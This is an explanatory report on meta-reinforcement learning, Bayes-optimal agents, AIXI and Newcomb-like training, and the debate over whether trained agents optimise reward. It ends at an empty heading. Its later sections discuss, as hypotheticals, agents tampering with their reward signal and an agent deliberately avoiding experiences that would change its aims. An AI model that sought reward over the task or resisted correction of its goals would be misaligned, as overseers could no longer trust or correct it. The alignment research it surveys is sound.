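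The network also needs to remember only part of the history. For the coin, it needs only the numbers of heads and tails. Heads-then-tails and tails-then-heads lead to the same predictions, so one memory state can serve for both. There are over a million possible sequences of 20 tosses but only 21 possible pairs of counts. The counts are a *sufficient statistic*, a summary of the history that keeps everything needed to predict or act optimally. When the DeepMind researchers trained a small recurrent network on coin tosses and plotted its memory in two dimensions, the states formed much the same lattice as the pairs of counts. In a class without such regularities, the number of cases to learn would grow exponentially with the length of the history.

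Training rewards a network for keeping the information its task requires, but not for discarding other information. So a network may also store the order of the tosses, and two networks with the same outputs may organise their memories differently.

### The swapping bandit in numbers

Let the good arm pay 1 with probability 0.8 and the bad arm with probability 0.2, and let the arms swap with probability 0.02 before each pull. Write $b$ for the probability, just before a pull, that the left arm is the good one. If the agent pulls left and gets nothing, Bayes's rule changes $b$ to

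$$b' = \frac{0.2\,b}{0.2\,b + 0.8\,(1-b)}.$$

After a reward, 0.8 and 0.2 change places. The arms may then swap, so the belief before the next pull is $0.98\,b' + 0.02\,(1-b')$.

During a long run of rewarded pulls on the left, $b$ settles at about 0.974. It can't go higher, because the possibility of a swap takes away as much confidence as each new reward adds. Then the rewards stop:

| Unrewarded pulls in a row | Belief that left was good on the last pull | Belief that left is good on the next pull | Expected reward, left | Expected reward, right |
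|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The agent should stay after one or two failures and switch after the third.

This comparison looks only at the next pull, which is enough here because both arms are equally informative. A reward on the left is four times as likely if the left arm is good as if it is bad, and so is the absence of a reward on the right. Whichever arm the agent pulls, it has the same probabilities of ending up with the same beliefs, so the future part of $Q$ is identical for both arms and only the immediate reward differs. The arms are equally informative because their reward probabilities, 0.8 and 0.2, add up to 1. With other probabilities, one arm could be more informative, and the agent might have reason to pull it even if it looked slightly worse.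 In general, the agent has to consider what it would learn from a pull, as on the eleven-armed machine in the previous section, where the best first pull gave little reward but identified the target.

The agent should choose an arm based on $b$, because "switch after three failures" doesn't cover every history. For example, if the agent switches to the right arm and the first pull there also fails, its belief in the right arm drops from 0.67 to 0.34, and it should switch straight back to the left. $b$ summarises the entire history in one number, so it is a sufficient statistic for this bandit. A recurrent network that tracked $b$, or anything from which it could recover $b$, would have all the memory it needed.

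Because $p$ acts as a prior, changing how often the arms swap in training changes when the agent should switch. With a swap probability of 0.2, it should switch after one failure, and with 0.002, after five. If the arms never swap within a lifetime, an agent that has seen 100 rewards in a row should need 101 failures before it switches. The reward and the network could be the same in all these cases, so the differences in behaviour come entirely from the class of environments.

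### Comparing trained networks with exact solutions

The derivation applies to a perfect maximiser, but gradient descent is not guaranteed to produce one. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang et al., 2020) measured how close real networks come. It used 14 tasks of 20 steps each, all with computable optimal solutions. In ten of them, the network predicted coin tosses, draws from three categories, or numbers from exponential and normal distributions. The other four were two-armed bandits, two with rewards of 0 or 1 and two with normally distributed rewards. The hidden parameters changed at the start of each 20-step run.

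The networks were LSTMs, a common kind of recurrent network whose memory cells can hold information over many steps. Mikulik and colleagues trained ten per task from different random weights, using the log loss for predictions and a policy gradient method for the bandits. The benchmark for predictions was the exact Bayesian formula. For the bandits it was an agent that always pulls the arm with the higher Gittins index. (Over only 20 pulls, this is strictly a close approximation to the optimum.)

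After training, the networks' behaviour was "virtually indistinguishable" from that of the benchmarks, and in the examples shown they still matched the benchmarks when the runs lasted 30 steps instead of 20. The evidence is stronger for predictions, where Mikulik and colleagues compared the probabilities at every step. For bandits they compared only the rewards, because several policies can be equally good. Two agents with the same average reward may still make different choices when the choice hardly matters.

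They also followed the networks through training. Networks with different starting weights behaved differently early on, then converged on the Bayes-optimal solution along similar paths. The networks improved unevenly across the 20 steps of a run, getting some parts of the task right before others.

Similar behaviour could still come from quite different computations, so Mikulik and colleagues borrowed a test from theoretical computer science. One machine *simulates* another if each state of the second can be translated into a state of the first in a way that preserves the transitions between states and the outputs. If each machine can simulate the other, they are computationally equivalent. A network with continuous memory can't be expected to match exactly, so the researchers reduced its memory to the two to four directions in which it varied most, trained a second network to do the translation,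 and measured the errors in the states and the outputs.

Translating the LSTM's memory into the Bayesian agent's state worked very well. The relevant counts could be recovered from the memory, and the Bayesian agent started from those counts gave almost the same outputs as the LSTM. Translating in the other direction worked less well, and the recovered memory states sometimes gave noticeably wrong outputs. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the LSTMs store more information than the task requires. Heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads have the same counts, so if they lead to different memory states, no translation from the counts can produce both. The method may also have added to the error, since it set all the remaining directions of the memory to their average values.

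A more serious weakness of the test is that, in the bandit tasks, the states of untrained networks were often about as easy to translate as those of trained ones. A large recurrent network with random weights tends to send every history to a different memory state, so it records the whole history by accident, and a flexible enough translator can extract the counts. Finding a sufficient statistic in a network's memory therefore doesn't show that training put it there, or that the network uses it. This will matter for whether anything in a network amounts to a represented utility. The evidence that training matters comes from the outputs, which the untrained networks got wrong.

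### When the conditions are strained

These tasks were favourable because the networks were large enough to represent the optimal policy, training found it, and the tests used the same class of tasks as the training. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (Genewein, Delétang and colleagues, 2023) calls the first two conditions realizability and convergence. The third is implicit in the derivation, because $p$ is the prior only for environments drawn from $p$.

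Memory is the most obvious part of realizability. Mikulik and colleagues also trained networks that saw only a fixed number of recent steps. Short windows hurt performance badly, and on some tasks even long windows did not fully restore it. Genewein and colleagues proved a more general limit. If a class contains, for example, two coins with different biases, no predictor without memory, however large, can approach the Bayesian mixture on both. Architecture may matter as well as size. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) claims that transformers can reproduce exact posteriors in controlled tasks, and that neural architectures differ in which steps of Bayesian inference they can carry out.

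Genewein and colleagues then tested the theory on a task similar to the swapping bandit, except that their networks made predictions instead of acting. Each sequence of 256 binary digits consisted of several segments with unmarked boundaries. The probability of a 1 was constant within each segment. An ideal predictor has to consider many possible sets of switching points, and exact algorithms that do this efficiently exist for only a few priors. One such algorithm, partition tree weighting, assumes a switch at the midpoint with probability 1/2, then a switch at the midpoint of each half with probability 1/2, and so on. Another, called LIN, averages over every possible way of dividing the sequence.

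The networks largely matched these algorithms. With data from the LIN prior, every architecture came very close to the optimum in all ten training runs. With data from the tree prior, the best run of every architecture except the simplest recurrent network was close to optimal, and results varied more between runs. That variation is a failure to converge, as was RL²'s shortfall on bandits with 50 arms.

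Genewein and colleagues also tested the networks outside the training class, on sequences with uniformly distributed segment lengths, which neither prior assumes. Networks trained on the LIN prior performed about as well as the exact LIN algorithm, so they had the weaknesses of a Bayesian with the wrong prior. Among networks trained on the tree prior, those that had fitted it best seemed to perform worst on these sequences. Predictions also got worse on sequences much longer than 256 symbols. The exact algorithm works for any length if it is set up for that length, but training had fitted the networks only to the lengths in the training data.

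*Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (2026) gives a clear case of a prior that persists. It trained transformers on regression problems, some of which came with a description of the solution that had a fixed probability of being relevant. When that probability was the same in testing, the networks made nearly optimal use of the descriptions. But networks trained on descriptions that were relevant 90 per cent of the time still gave them a weight of about 0.88 when every test description was relevant. A description was then worth only 60 per cent as many examples to these networks as to an optimal predictor. The networks could not detect the change, because a description on its own gives no sign of how reliable the others are.

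Even inside the class, it isn't always obvious which prior a network has acquired. Developers often draw a limited number of tasks from a broad distribution and train on them repeatedly. Strictly, $p$ is then the distribution over the limited set, and a full optimiser should behave as if no other tasks existed. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) compared transformers with two Bayesian predictors, one whose prior covered only the training tasks and one whose prior was the broad distribution. The comparison used three kinds of problem, including drawing balls from urns of unknown composition.

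The networks matched the narrow predictor when trained on few tasks and the broad one when trained on many, even though the narrow one has a lower loss on the training distribution. With an intermediate number of tasks, they first behaved like the broad predictor and moved to the narrow one as training continued. Wurgaft and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between loss and complexity. Memorising thousands of urns is complicated, and training favours simpler solutions until it has gone on long enough for the lower loss to outweigh the added complexity. A model built on this idea, with three adjustable parameters, predicted the networks' outputs almost perfectly throughout training. So a network can generalise better than the derivation implies because it has not fully optimised its objective.

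In *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) recover a network's prior more directly. For coin tosses, they let the network generate long sequences by sampling from its own predictions. The share of heads in each sequence counts as one draw from the network's implicit prior, or from its posterior if the sequence continues from observed tosses. The sampled priors and posteriors were close to the exact distributions. The method also reproduced the shifts between narrow and broad priors that Wurgaft and colleagues had found.

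This method can reveal differences that comparing point predictions would miss, because different posteriors can have the same average. However, it is valid only if the network's predictions are consistent enough to define a prior. For one regression network given an unfamiliar prompt, the recovered posterior matched neither benchmark, and Aswadi and colleagues could not tell whether the network or the method caused the mismatch.

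Recent tests of that consistency have had mixed results. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) reported that transformers trained on a mixture of task families behaved like a Bayesian mixture, and that the gap to one of the Bayesian benchmarks essentially vanished after three or four examples. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) reached a much less favourable conclusion about decision-pretrained transformers on bandits.

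In theory, such transformers should behave like Thompson sampling instead of the Bayes-optimal policy. On the swapping bandit after one failure, for example, Thompson sampling would pull the right arm 11 per cent of the time, whereas the Bayes-optimal agent would never do so. Thompson sampling is still Bayesian in its beliefs, and this has two consequences that one can test:

- Histories with the same sufficient statistic should lead to the same action probabilities. Chen and colleagues reordered the pulls in a history, or replaced the individual rewards from an arm with others around the same average.
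- Beliefs should not drift in a predictable direction. If the agent now gives the left arm a probability of 0.7, and we continue the history with the agent's own predictions, that probability may rise or fall, but its average over many continuations should still be 0.7. Testing this required variants of the transformer that also predict rewards.

The transformers failed every test of the first property, and the variants failed nearly every test of the second. Designing the network to ignore order made it pass the reordering test but not the others.

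These failures are real, but the tests are better at detecting a discrepancy than at measuring how much it matters. With 5,000 sampled histories per test, they can easily detect even a small systematic difference. Some of the same networks earned almost as much reward as Thompson sampling. The networks were also trained by imitation, so the results don't directly contradict what Mikulik and colleagues found for agents trained on reward.

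An agent can be a very good maximiser of its training reward without having the exactly consistent beliefs of an ideal Bayesian, because the outer loop weights each error by how often it occurs and how much it reduces return. For example, when an agent on the swapping bandit has a belief of 0.51 that the left arm is better, choosing the right arm lowers its expected reward on that pull by only 0.012. Correcting this mistake would raise the average return only slightly, and by even less if the history that leads to it is rare.

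## What is lost when an agent is trained in advance instead of learning online?

On the swapping bandit, an agent with frozen weights can lose track of the better arm and find it again within a few pulls. But it cannot correct a fault in the weights themselves, while an agent that learns online might. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is the usual ideal of an agent that learns everything while in use.

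AIXI uses the same formula for $Q$ as the Bayes-optimal agent in the previous section, but its class of environments contains every environment that a computer program could simulate. Environment $e$ gets a prior weight proportional to $2^{-K(e)}$, where $K(e)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it, so each extra bit halves the weight. No computer can run AIXI, because the computer would have to consider infinitely many programs, some of which never finish.

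AIXI and a frozen network both use a fixed rule for turning histories into actions. AIXI learns only by updating its posterior. Freezing alone therefore can't explain what an agent loses when it is trained in advance. The loss comes from a narrower class of environments and from weights that only approximate the best policy for that class.

### The self-optimising property

Let $V_e^{\pi}(T)$ be the total reward that policy $\pi$ can expect from $T$ steps in environment $e$, and $V_e^{*}(T)$ the most that any policy could expect there, including one designed with full knowledge of $e$. A policy is *self-optimising* for a class if its average shortfall per step vanishes in every member of the class:

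$$\frac{V_e^{*}(T) - V_e^{\pi}(T)}{T} \to 0 \quad \text{as } T \to \infty.$$

On an ordinary two-armed bandit, an agent that keeps testing both arms, but tests the worse-looking one less and less often, ends up with the average reward of the better arm.

Hutter proved that if any policy is self-optimising for a class, the Bayes-optimal policy is too, provided that its prior gives every member a positive weight. (Strictly, this is the Bayes-optimal policy for a lifetime of $T$ steps, so it can change with $T$.) The proof is short. Average the shortfall over the class:

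$$\sum_e p(e)\,\frac{V_e^{*}(T) - V_e^{\pi}(T)}{T}.$$

The Bayes-optimal policy minimizes this sum, so if any policy brings it to 0 in the limit, the Bayes-optimal policy does too. No term can be negative, because no policy does better in $e$ than the best policy for $e$, so each term also goes to 0. Dividing a term by $p(e)$ gives the shortfall in that one environment, which therefore goes to 0 as well.

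Some classes of environments have no self-optimising policy. Suppose one two-armed slot machine jams permanently if the first pull is on the left, and another jams permanently if the first pull is on the right. Whichever arm an agent tries first, it earns nothing on one of the two machines. A program can simulate either machine, so AIXI's class contains both, and AIXI is not self-optimising across that class. The guarantee holds only for smaller classes without such traps.

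A bad prior can also do lasting damage to an agent that acts. In pure prediction, a bad prior causes a limited amount of error before the data correct it. But an agent that starts out fairly sure that the right arm jams the machine may never pull that arm, and so never find out that it was wrong.

### Outside the class

The last step of the proof divides by $p(e)$, so it fails if $p(e)$ is 0. The consequences can be severe even on a harmless machine. For example, the Bayesian agent from the previous section expects the arms to pay with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 and to swap with probability 0.02 before each pull. It might instead face a machine whose left arm pays 1 on odd-numbered pulls and 0 on even-numbered pulls, and whose right arm does the reverse.

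Suppose the agent starts undecided and pulls the left arm. It gets a reward, and its belief that the left arm is good rises to 0.79. It pulls left again, gets nothing, and the belief falls to 0.48. So it switches to the right arm, just when the left one would have given a reward. The right arm gives nothing, which raises the agent's belief in the left arm back to 0.78, and it returns to the left just when the right one would have given a reward. After the first pull it never gets another reward, however long it plays. Choosing at random or staying on one arm would get a reward on half the pulls.

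The agent's history contains all the evidence it needs, but its prior allows only bad luck and random swaps as explanations. AIXI would give the alternating machine substantial weight because a very short program can simulate it. Online learning could also help. Any departure from the losing pattern immediately gives a reward of 1, so further policy-gradient updates would make departures more likely if the agent's choices had some randomness and someone still measured the reward.

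A trained network might not fail the way the Bayesian agent does. Under this pattern of play, thirty failures in a row have a probability of about one in a trillion in the training class, so training hardly constrains what the network does after them. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026) points out that a network matching the exact Bayesian solution inside its training class can deviate from it arbitrarily outside that class, depending on its architecture.

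### Is the trained policy an agent?

A policy that works only in environments like those it was trained on may not deserve to be called an agent. The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy has given two informal definitions of an agent. The algorithmic definition is a system that learns models of its environment, uses them to plan towards a goal, and carries out the plans. The other definition is based only on performance. It defines an agent as a system that effectively pursues a goal in an unknown environment, which requires it to do well in many different environments.

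Kosoy concludes that, on either definition, the case for calling the training process an agent is stronger than the case for the policy it produces. A reinforcement learning algorithm learns about its environment, at least implicitly, then produces a policy as its plan and carries out that plan when the policy runs. The policy alone may be useless in any other environment unless it can itself do reinforcement learning in context, and Kosoy thinks it far from obvious that a given policy can. She thinks that ending training before deployment, rather than learning online, weakens the case for calling the whole system an agent but doesn't eliminate it. Even an online learner can fail if its environment changes or doesn't fit its assumptions.

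Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, would rather not call trained policies agents. He argues that the usage is traditional but has no good justification, and that it does more harm than good. Kosoy thinks he has a point but takes it too far.

Turner's advice suits a network that has only learned to pull left, because the word "agent" suggests goals and planning, and such a network gives no evidence of either. The early meta-trained bandit agents have a better claim to the word, because they used rewards to find the better arm on machines they had never seen. They meet Kosoy's performance definition within their class, though the alternating machine shows that a policy can abruptly stop meeting it. We can't tell from their rewards alone whether they meet the algorithmic definition, because that depends on what happens inside the network.

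### Choosing actions, policies and agents

Training in advance also has an advantage over AIXI. In *action theory is not policy theory is not agent theory*, Cole Wyeth sorts theories of rational choice by what they evaluate:

- *Action theory* looks for the best action and walls the decision maker off from the rest of the world. Wyeth places reinforcement learning here, with AIXI as arguably its general solution.
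- *Policy theory* looks for the best policy when the environment may know something about the policy and respond to it.
- *Agent theory* looks for the best thing to build, given that it will be a physical part of the world.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls agents like AIXI "dualistic" because they exist outside their environment and exchange only actions and observations with it. AIXI's prior therefore excludes environments that inspect AIXI itself. The outer loop of meta-learning, by contrast, can compare whole sets of weights by the return each produces. If the training environment reacts to the policy, that return includes the effects of the reaction.

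The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent can take either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a transparent box containing \$1,000. Before the agent chooses, a predictor puts \$1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expects the agent to take both. Whatever the opaque box contains, taking both gives \$1,000 more than taking it alone, yet agents known to take only the opaque box end up with much more money.

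Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, turned this into a repeated task. Write $q$ for the agent's probability of taking one box. The predictor fills the opaque box, now worth 10, with probability $q$, and the transparent box is worth 5. One box then pays $10q$ on average and two boxes pay $10q + 5$, so the policy as a whole earns

$$q \cdot 10q + (1-q)(10q+5) = 5 + 5q.$$

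The best policy is to always take one box, which earns 10. But for any fixed $q$, taking both earns 5 more. Bell and colleagues studied algorithms that estimate a value for each action and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. They proved that if the estimates become accurate, such a learner can settle only on a *ratifiable* policy, meaning one in which every action the agent takes is the best one given that it has that policy. Here the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes, which earns 5.

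Exploration is part of the problem. An agent that nearly always takes one box gets 15 when it tries taking two, because the predictor expected it to take one. *Embedded Agency* explains that, in general, exploration misleads an agent when acting at random has different results from acting reliably. With too little exploration, a learner may keep taking one box because it never finds out what it would get by taking two.

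Some of these tasks have no stable solution for a learner of this kind. In another of Bell and colleagues' examples, Death predicts the agent's policy and waits in whichever of two cities he expects the agent to visit. The best policy is to choose each city with equal probability, which is also ratifiable. But an agent that always favours the action with the highest estimated value, apart from occasional exploration, can't settle on an even mixture, so it never converges.

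Whether advance training finds the one-box policy depends on the update rule. Raising $q$ makes the agent give up the transparent box more often, which changes the expected reward at a rate of $-5$, and makes the predictor fill the opaque box more often, which changes it at a rate of $+10$. The ordinary policy gradient includes only the first effect, because it credits actions with the rewards that follow them and has no term for the predictor's response. It would therefore push the network towards taking both boxes. An outer loop would push the network towards taking only the opaque box if it changed the weights slightly, measured the average return again and kept the changes that improved it. Bell and colleagues leave policy gradients for later work, but they cite results in which learners that assign values to whole policies find the best of the policies they consider.

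If the outer loop finds the one-box policy, freezing the weights keeps the agent earning 10. An online learner that estimates the value of each action would discover that two-boxing can earn 15, switch to it, and end up earning 5. But the frozen agent's advantage depends on the predictor behaving in deployment as it did in training. If the boxes are filled without regard to the policy, the frozen agent gives up 5 every time and gets nothing in return.

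Developers can build training environments of this kind. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the environment a copy of the agent, so the environment can check what the agent would do in other circumstances. One-boxing is also optimal in the paper's version of Newcomb's problem.

It is less clear how much this matters outside thought experiments. Bell and colleagues think such situations are common. For example, people who know that self-driving cars always brake may cut in front of them. A policy of careful driving is then slower than a trial of careful driving on random days would suggest. Wyeth knows of no useful industrial application of policy theory and doubts that humans need it much. The self-driving car is a reasonable answer to that doubt, although most of the car's surroundings still respond only to what it does.

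Wyeth also objects to searching for good agents in simulation, because a simulator never exactly matches the world and what works in one may not work in the other. This applies even to evolutionary algorithms in physics simulators, which come close to agent theory because they select whole agents by how well they perform. Newcomb-like tasks make the problem harder, since the developers would also have to simulate how people will respond to the finished agent.

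### Training on the outputs of all programs

One way to reduce this gap is to broaden the class until little falls outside it. For prediction, the ideal is Solomonoff induction, which applies Bayes's rule to all computer programs and favors short ones in the same way as AIXI. If the shortest program for a stream of data is $N$ bits long, Solomonoff induction makes fewer than $N$ errors and then predicts the rest perfectly.

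In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) tried to train networks to approximate Solomonoff induction. They fed random programs to a universal Turing machine, a simple computer that can run any program, and trained the networks to predict the outputs. Random bits produce a particular program of length $\ell$ with probability $2^{-\ell}$, so the training data are already weighted toward short programs, as Solomonoff induction requires. By the mixture argument, a network that fully minimised its loss on unlimited data of this kind would match Solomonoff induction.

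The practical version had to be finite, so each program ran for 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells and could output at most 256 symbols. Most random programs produce dull output. Grau-Moya and colleagues proved that they could favour more interesting programs without losing universality, as long as every finite program kept a positive probability and some other mild conditions held. Their altered distribution produced interesting programs 137 times as often as the original.

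Larger networks predicted the outputs better, and all the networks beat a loose bound calculated from the programs that generated the data. Transformers trained on these outputs also became slightly more accurate on algorithmic tasks such as arithmetic and reversing strings. They failed on sequences four times as long as those in training. Grau-Moya and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee their networks have the universality of Solomonoff induction.

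*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) addresses the gap between the theory and the evidence. It argues that good compression is weak evidence of Solomonoff induction, because any sufficiently general predictor exploits statistical regularities, though it grants that constructions based on a universal machine have a principled basis. The transfer to algorithmic tasks is better evidence than compression alone, but the gain was small.

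Even a network very close to the ideal could fail badly on rare programs. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, consider a predictor whose average loss exceeds the ideal by at most $\eta$ bits. In an environment with prior weight $w$, this raises the limit on the total squared error from the familiar order of $\log(1/w)$ to the order of

$$\log\frac{1}{w} + \frac{\eta}{w}.$$

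For an environment whose shortest program is 30 bits long, ignoring constant factors, the first term is about 30 and the second, with $\eta = 0.001$, is about a million. Li and Teng show that errors of this order can occur. They choose a beginning that is very rare in training and replace the ideal predictions after it with uniform guesses. This hardly affects the average loss, but in an environment that always starts that way, the predictions are bad every time.

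That is a worst case, and real networks needn't make their errors where they do the most damage. Averaged over the training prior, the extra error is at most about $0.7\eta$. Developers can also protect a group of environments by training on it more often. If the group makes up a share $\lambda$ of the training data, its average penalty is at most on the order of $\log(1/\lambda) + \eta/\lambda$, however rare the group was before. A universal class gives every computable environment some weight, but developers still have to decide which ones deserve more.

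These results concern prediction, and Genewein and colleagues stress that prediction alone isn't enough for acting well. A universal class for agents would need programs that respond to actions and give rewards. It would also contain the two jamming machines, so even a network that learned the class perfectly would not be self-optimising across it.

A theoretical framework published in November 2025 extends AIXI to embedded agents, which are part of the world they predict. These agents use Bayesian inference to predict their own actions as well as their observations, so they must also be uncertain about themselves. When several interact, each can reason about others that run similar algorithms, which allows forms of cooperation that agents separate from their environment can't reach. With a Solomonoff prior, they can form consistent predictions of one another. The framework removes the separation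 between AIXI and its environment, but only for idealised agents. A network trained in advance to approximate one would still have to learn from a finite sample of worlds, including worlds that contain other agents like itself.

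## Why can the training reward predict behaviour after training has ended?

Once the developers freeze the weights, the training reward can no longer change them, and the developers may no longer calculate it in deployment. But someone who knows that the agent on the circle received a reward of 1 for every step at the goal can still guess where it will spend its time on a new circle. This prediction doesn't depend on the common explanation that the agent wants reward.

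### Prediction by selection

During training, the outer loop kept moving the weights towards values that produced high-scoring behaviour. The frozen weights are the result of that process, so an observer who knows how behaviour was scored also knows something about how the agent will behave. Biologists use fitness in the same way. They can predict that a blackbird will feed its chicks, because blackbirds that fed their chicks left more descendants. The bird doesn't need a concept of descendants for this prediction to be correct.

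For a trained agent, the prediction can be made quantitative. Let $S_e$ be the agent's expected shortfall in environment $e$, compared with the most that any policy could earn there. It is never negative. If its average over the class is $\varepsilon$, then for a newly drawn environment

$$P(S_e \ge \delta) \le \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}.$$

Suppose the agent's average shortfall is 2 units of reward per lifetime. Then it can fall short by 10 or more in at most a fifth of new environments. This holds even if nobody scores the agent in the new environment, as long as the environment comes from the training class and the agent gets the same kinds of inputs as before, including the reward if that was one of them.

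We can learn little from this explanation about why the agent behaves as it does. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, holds as a general principle that we should expect AI systems to have whatever motivations lead to behaviour that gets those motivations selected. Quite different motivations can meet this condition. Its *Fitness-Seekers* describes systems that seek reward or something close to it, systems that earn reward only because being selected serves some further goal, and systems with a patchwork of narrower motivations that together happen to score well. All of these can behave almost identically in training, but *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* warns that they can still lead to radically different outcomes in deployment.

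For the prediction to be this simple, selection must also have stopped. When a reader of *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* asked about systems that keep learning once deployed, the reply was that one must specify which moment in deployment to predict, because selection continues up to that moment.

### Turner's argument

Turner made the best-known case against assuming that trained agents want reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he argues that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning will not come to value their reward signal primarily and for its own sake, and that reward should not be understood as a kind of utility function. A utility function expresses how good outcomes are relative to one another, whereas reward changes the network.

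He defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. An agent can meet this definition without representing reward internally.

Turner's main example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever the robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the rubbish going in, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. Later the robot learns that the button causes these updates. Turner asks why the robot would then press the button itself. Doing so would make it more likely to press the button again, but training has never strengthened computations that choose actions in order to get the button pressed.

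In the policy-gradient update, reward only multiplies the change in an action's probability. If "rubbish in the bin" and "button pressed" would give the same rewards for everything that happens in training, they produce the same updates and the same final weights, so the update rule can't make the robot care about one rather than the other. Turner's first claim therefore needs a further assumption about which computations form first. He expects an agent to learn to pursue things that go along with reward, such as tidiness, before it has any thoughts about reward. By the time it does, it would have a reason to leave the button alone, since pressing it could change what it pursues.

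Turner argues that selecting agents for high reward need not produce agents that aim at high reward, since evolution selected organisms for genetic fitness without making them try to maximise it. Training also selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. For example, if an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects.

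Turner thinks mathematical guarantees that reinforcement learning finds the reward-maximising policy don't support the objection either, because they assume thorough exploration. An agent that tried every action in the real world would soon destroy itself, and an agent that never tries tampering with its reward may never learn that tampering increases it.

The second claim concerns what reward is for. Discussing natural agents, de Font Reaulx distinguishes requiring reward to provide signals for updating from requiring it to be something the agent tries to achieve. Turner is right that a signal can do the first without doing the second. Developers can still choose a reward because it expresses what they prefer, and an observer can still use the return as an ascribed utility, as with the Bayes-optimal agent. But the claim implies that we can't infer from either practice that the agent itself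 has that utility.

Turner does accept that agents may come to value reward as a secondary matter, that some people care about it for its own sake, and that some training algorithm might produce reward optimisers. In September 2023 he added a note to the essay limiting its claims to model-free policy-gradient methods, which improve a policy directly from experience without learning a model of the environment to plan with.

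### A model-free method can train a reward optimiser

The writer Gwern thinks the argument fails even within that scope. His reply, in the LessWrong forum discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, rests on meta-learning. He compares a network that has learned only to pull left with a recurrent network that changes arms when the payouts swap. The same model-free method can train both. He agrees that reward is not the first network's target. But he argues that the second has learned an inner algorithm that models the machine and picks the arm it predicts will pay out, so reward is that inner algorithm's target, even though the outer algorithm that trained the network contains no model.

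Gwern also uses evolution as evidence. Evolution cannot plan, yet it produced people who plan several moves ahead to win at Go. This use of evolution is compatible with Turner's. Evolution shows that a process that cannot plan can produce systems that optimise something, and that they need not optimise what the process selected for.

Gwern's description of the recurrent network goes beyond what its behaviour establishes. He himself points out that such a network could be replaced by a one-line rule that keeps or reverses the last action depending on how many recent pulls paid out. The rule would save millions of calculations per decision, and it would also adapt to swaps without modelling the machine or comparing expected rewards. The network's adaptation does show that it uses the reward to choose actions, which is enough to refute the inference that a policy trained by a model-free outer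 loop ignores reward.

It doesn't yet make the network a reward optimiser in Turner's sense. Turner defines a reward optimiser by what it does when it can get reward without completing the task, or complete the task without getting reward. On the bandit, the task is to pull the rewarded arm, so the agent never faces that choice. Gwern also says that whether meta-learning produces reward-driven agents depends on the environments, the amount of computing power and data, and how far training has converged.

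One contributor to the discussion argued that AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, optimises reward because it searches for the moves with the highest predicted chance of winning. Turner agrees that a system optimises reward if most of its power comes from explicit search on an explicit reward, but he doesn't think AlphaZero as a whole fits that description. Another contributor expected any sufficiently capable agent that plans with a good model to aim at reward, and suggested that humans do too, though badly.

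### Would training favour attention to reward?

In the comments on *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano challenges the first claim more directly. He argues that a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world will tend to earn more reward by choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, so gradient descent should favour the first approach over time. Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, replies that an agent might adopt the task as its goal early, when task and reward coincide, and then deliberately avoid experiences that would change its aims. Christiano thinks this would require the reward to match task completion perfectly in practice. Lukas Finnveden gives an example of an imperfect match, in which an agent trained on human ratings can almost always do slightly better by working out what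 the rater will like. Byrnes answers that other pressures in training, such as a penalty on complicated weights, could outweigh a small advantage.

The strength of Christiano's argument depends a lot on how much an agent gains by responding to reward, and in meta-learning that gain can be very large. On the simplest swapping bandit, responding to the last reward can nearly double the average reward, but on a machine whose left arm always gives the reward, it gains nothing. The argument is therefore much stronger for varied classes of environments than for a single fixed task.

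The cryptographer Wei Dai suggests how an agent could start trying to raise its reward. If a curious agent receives the reward as an input, it might notice the number, consider trying to raise it, and decide against it. Training would then favour a slight change in the weights that made the agent decide to try. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner helped shape the essay, objects that training wouldn't favour this change, because it only strengthens what the agent actually tries.

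The networks in this report don't need such deliberation to start using the reward input. A recurrent network with random starting weights responds slightly to each input, including the last reward. If some of these accidental responses lead to better pulls, the policy gradient can strengthen them. Even then, as Turner answered Wei Dai, an agent may predict or use a signal without making it a goal.

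Several commenters thought they already knew the main lesson. Evan Hubinger and Chris van Merwijk pointed to *Risks from Learned Optimization*, their 2019 paper with colleagues, which separates the objective used in training from any objective the trained system acquires. Richard Ngo avoids the phrase "the agent's optimization target" and asks separately what the learning algorithm optimises and what the policy does.

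Developers also push agents towards reward. Researchers who invent reinforcement learning algorithms want systems that score well, and they discard designs that don't. In meta-learning, they add the previous reward to the agent's inputs and vary the tasks because this raises the return. Turner agrees that this pressure deserves attention, but he has doubted that it is strong enough to produce policies that care about reward.

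### Turner's later defence

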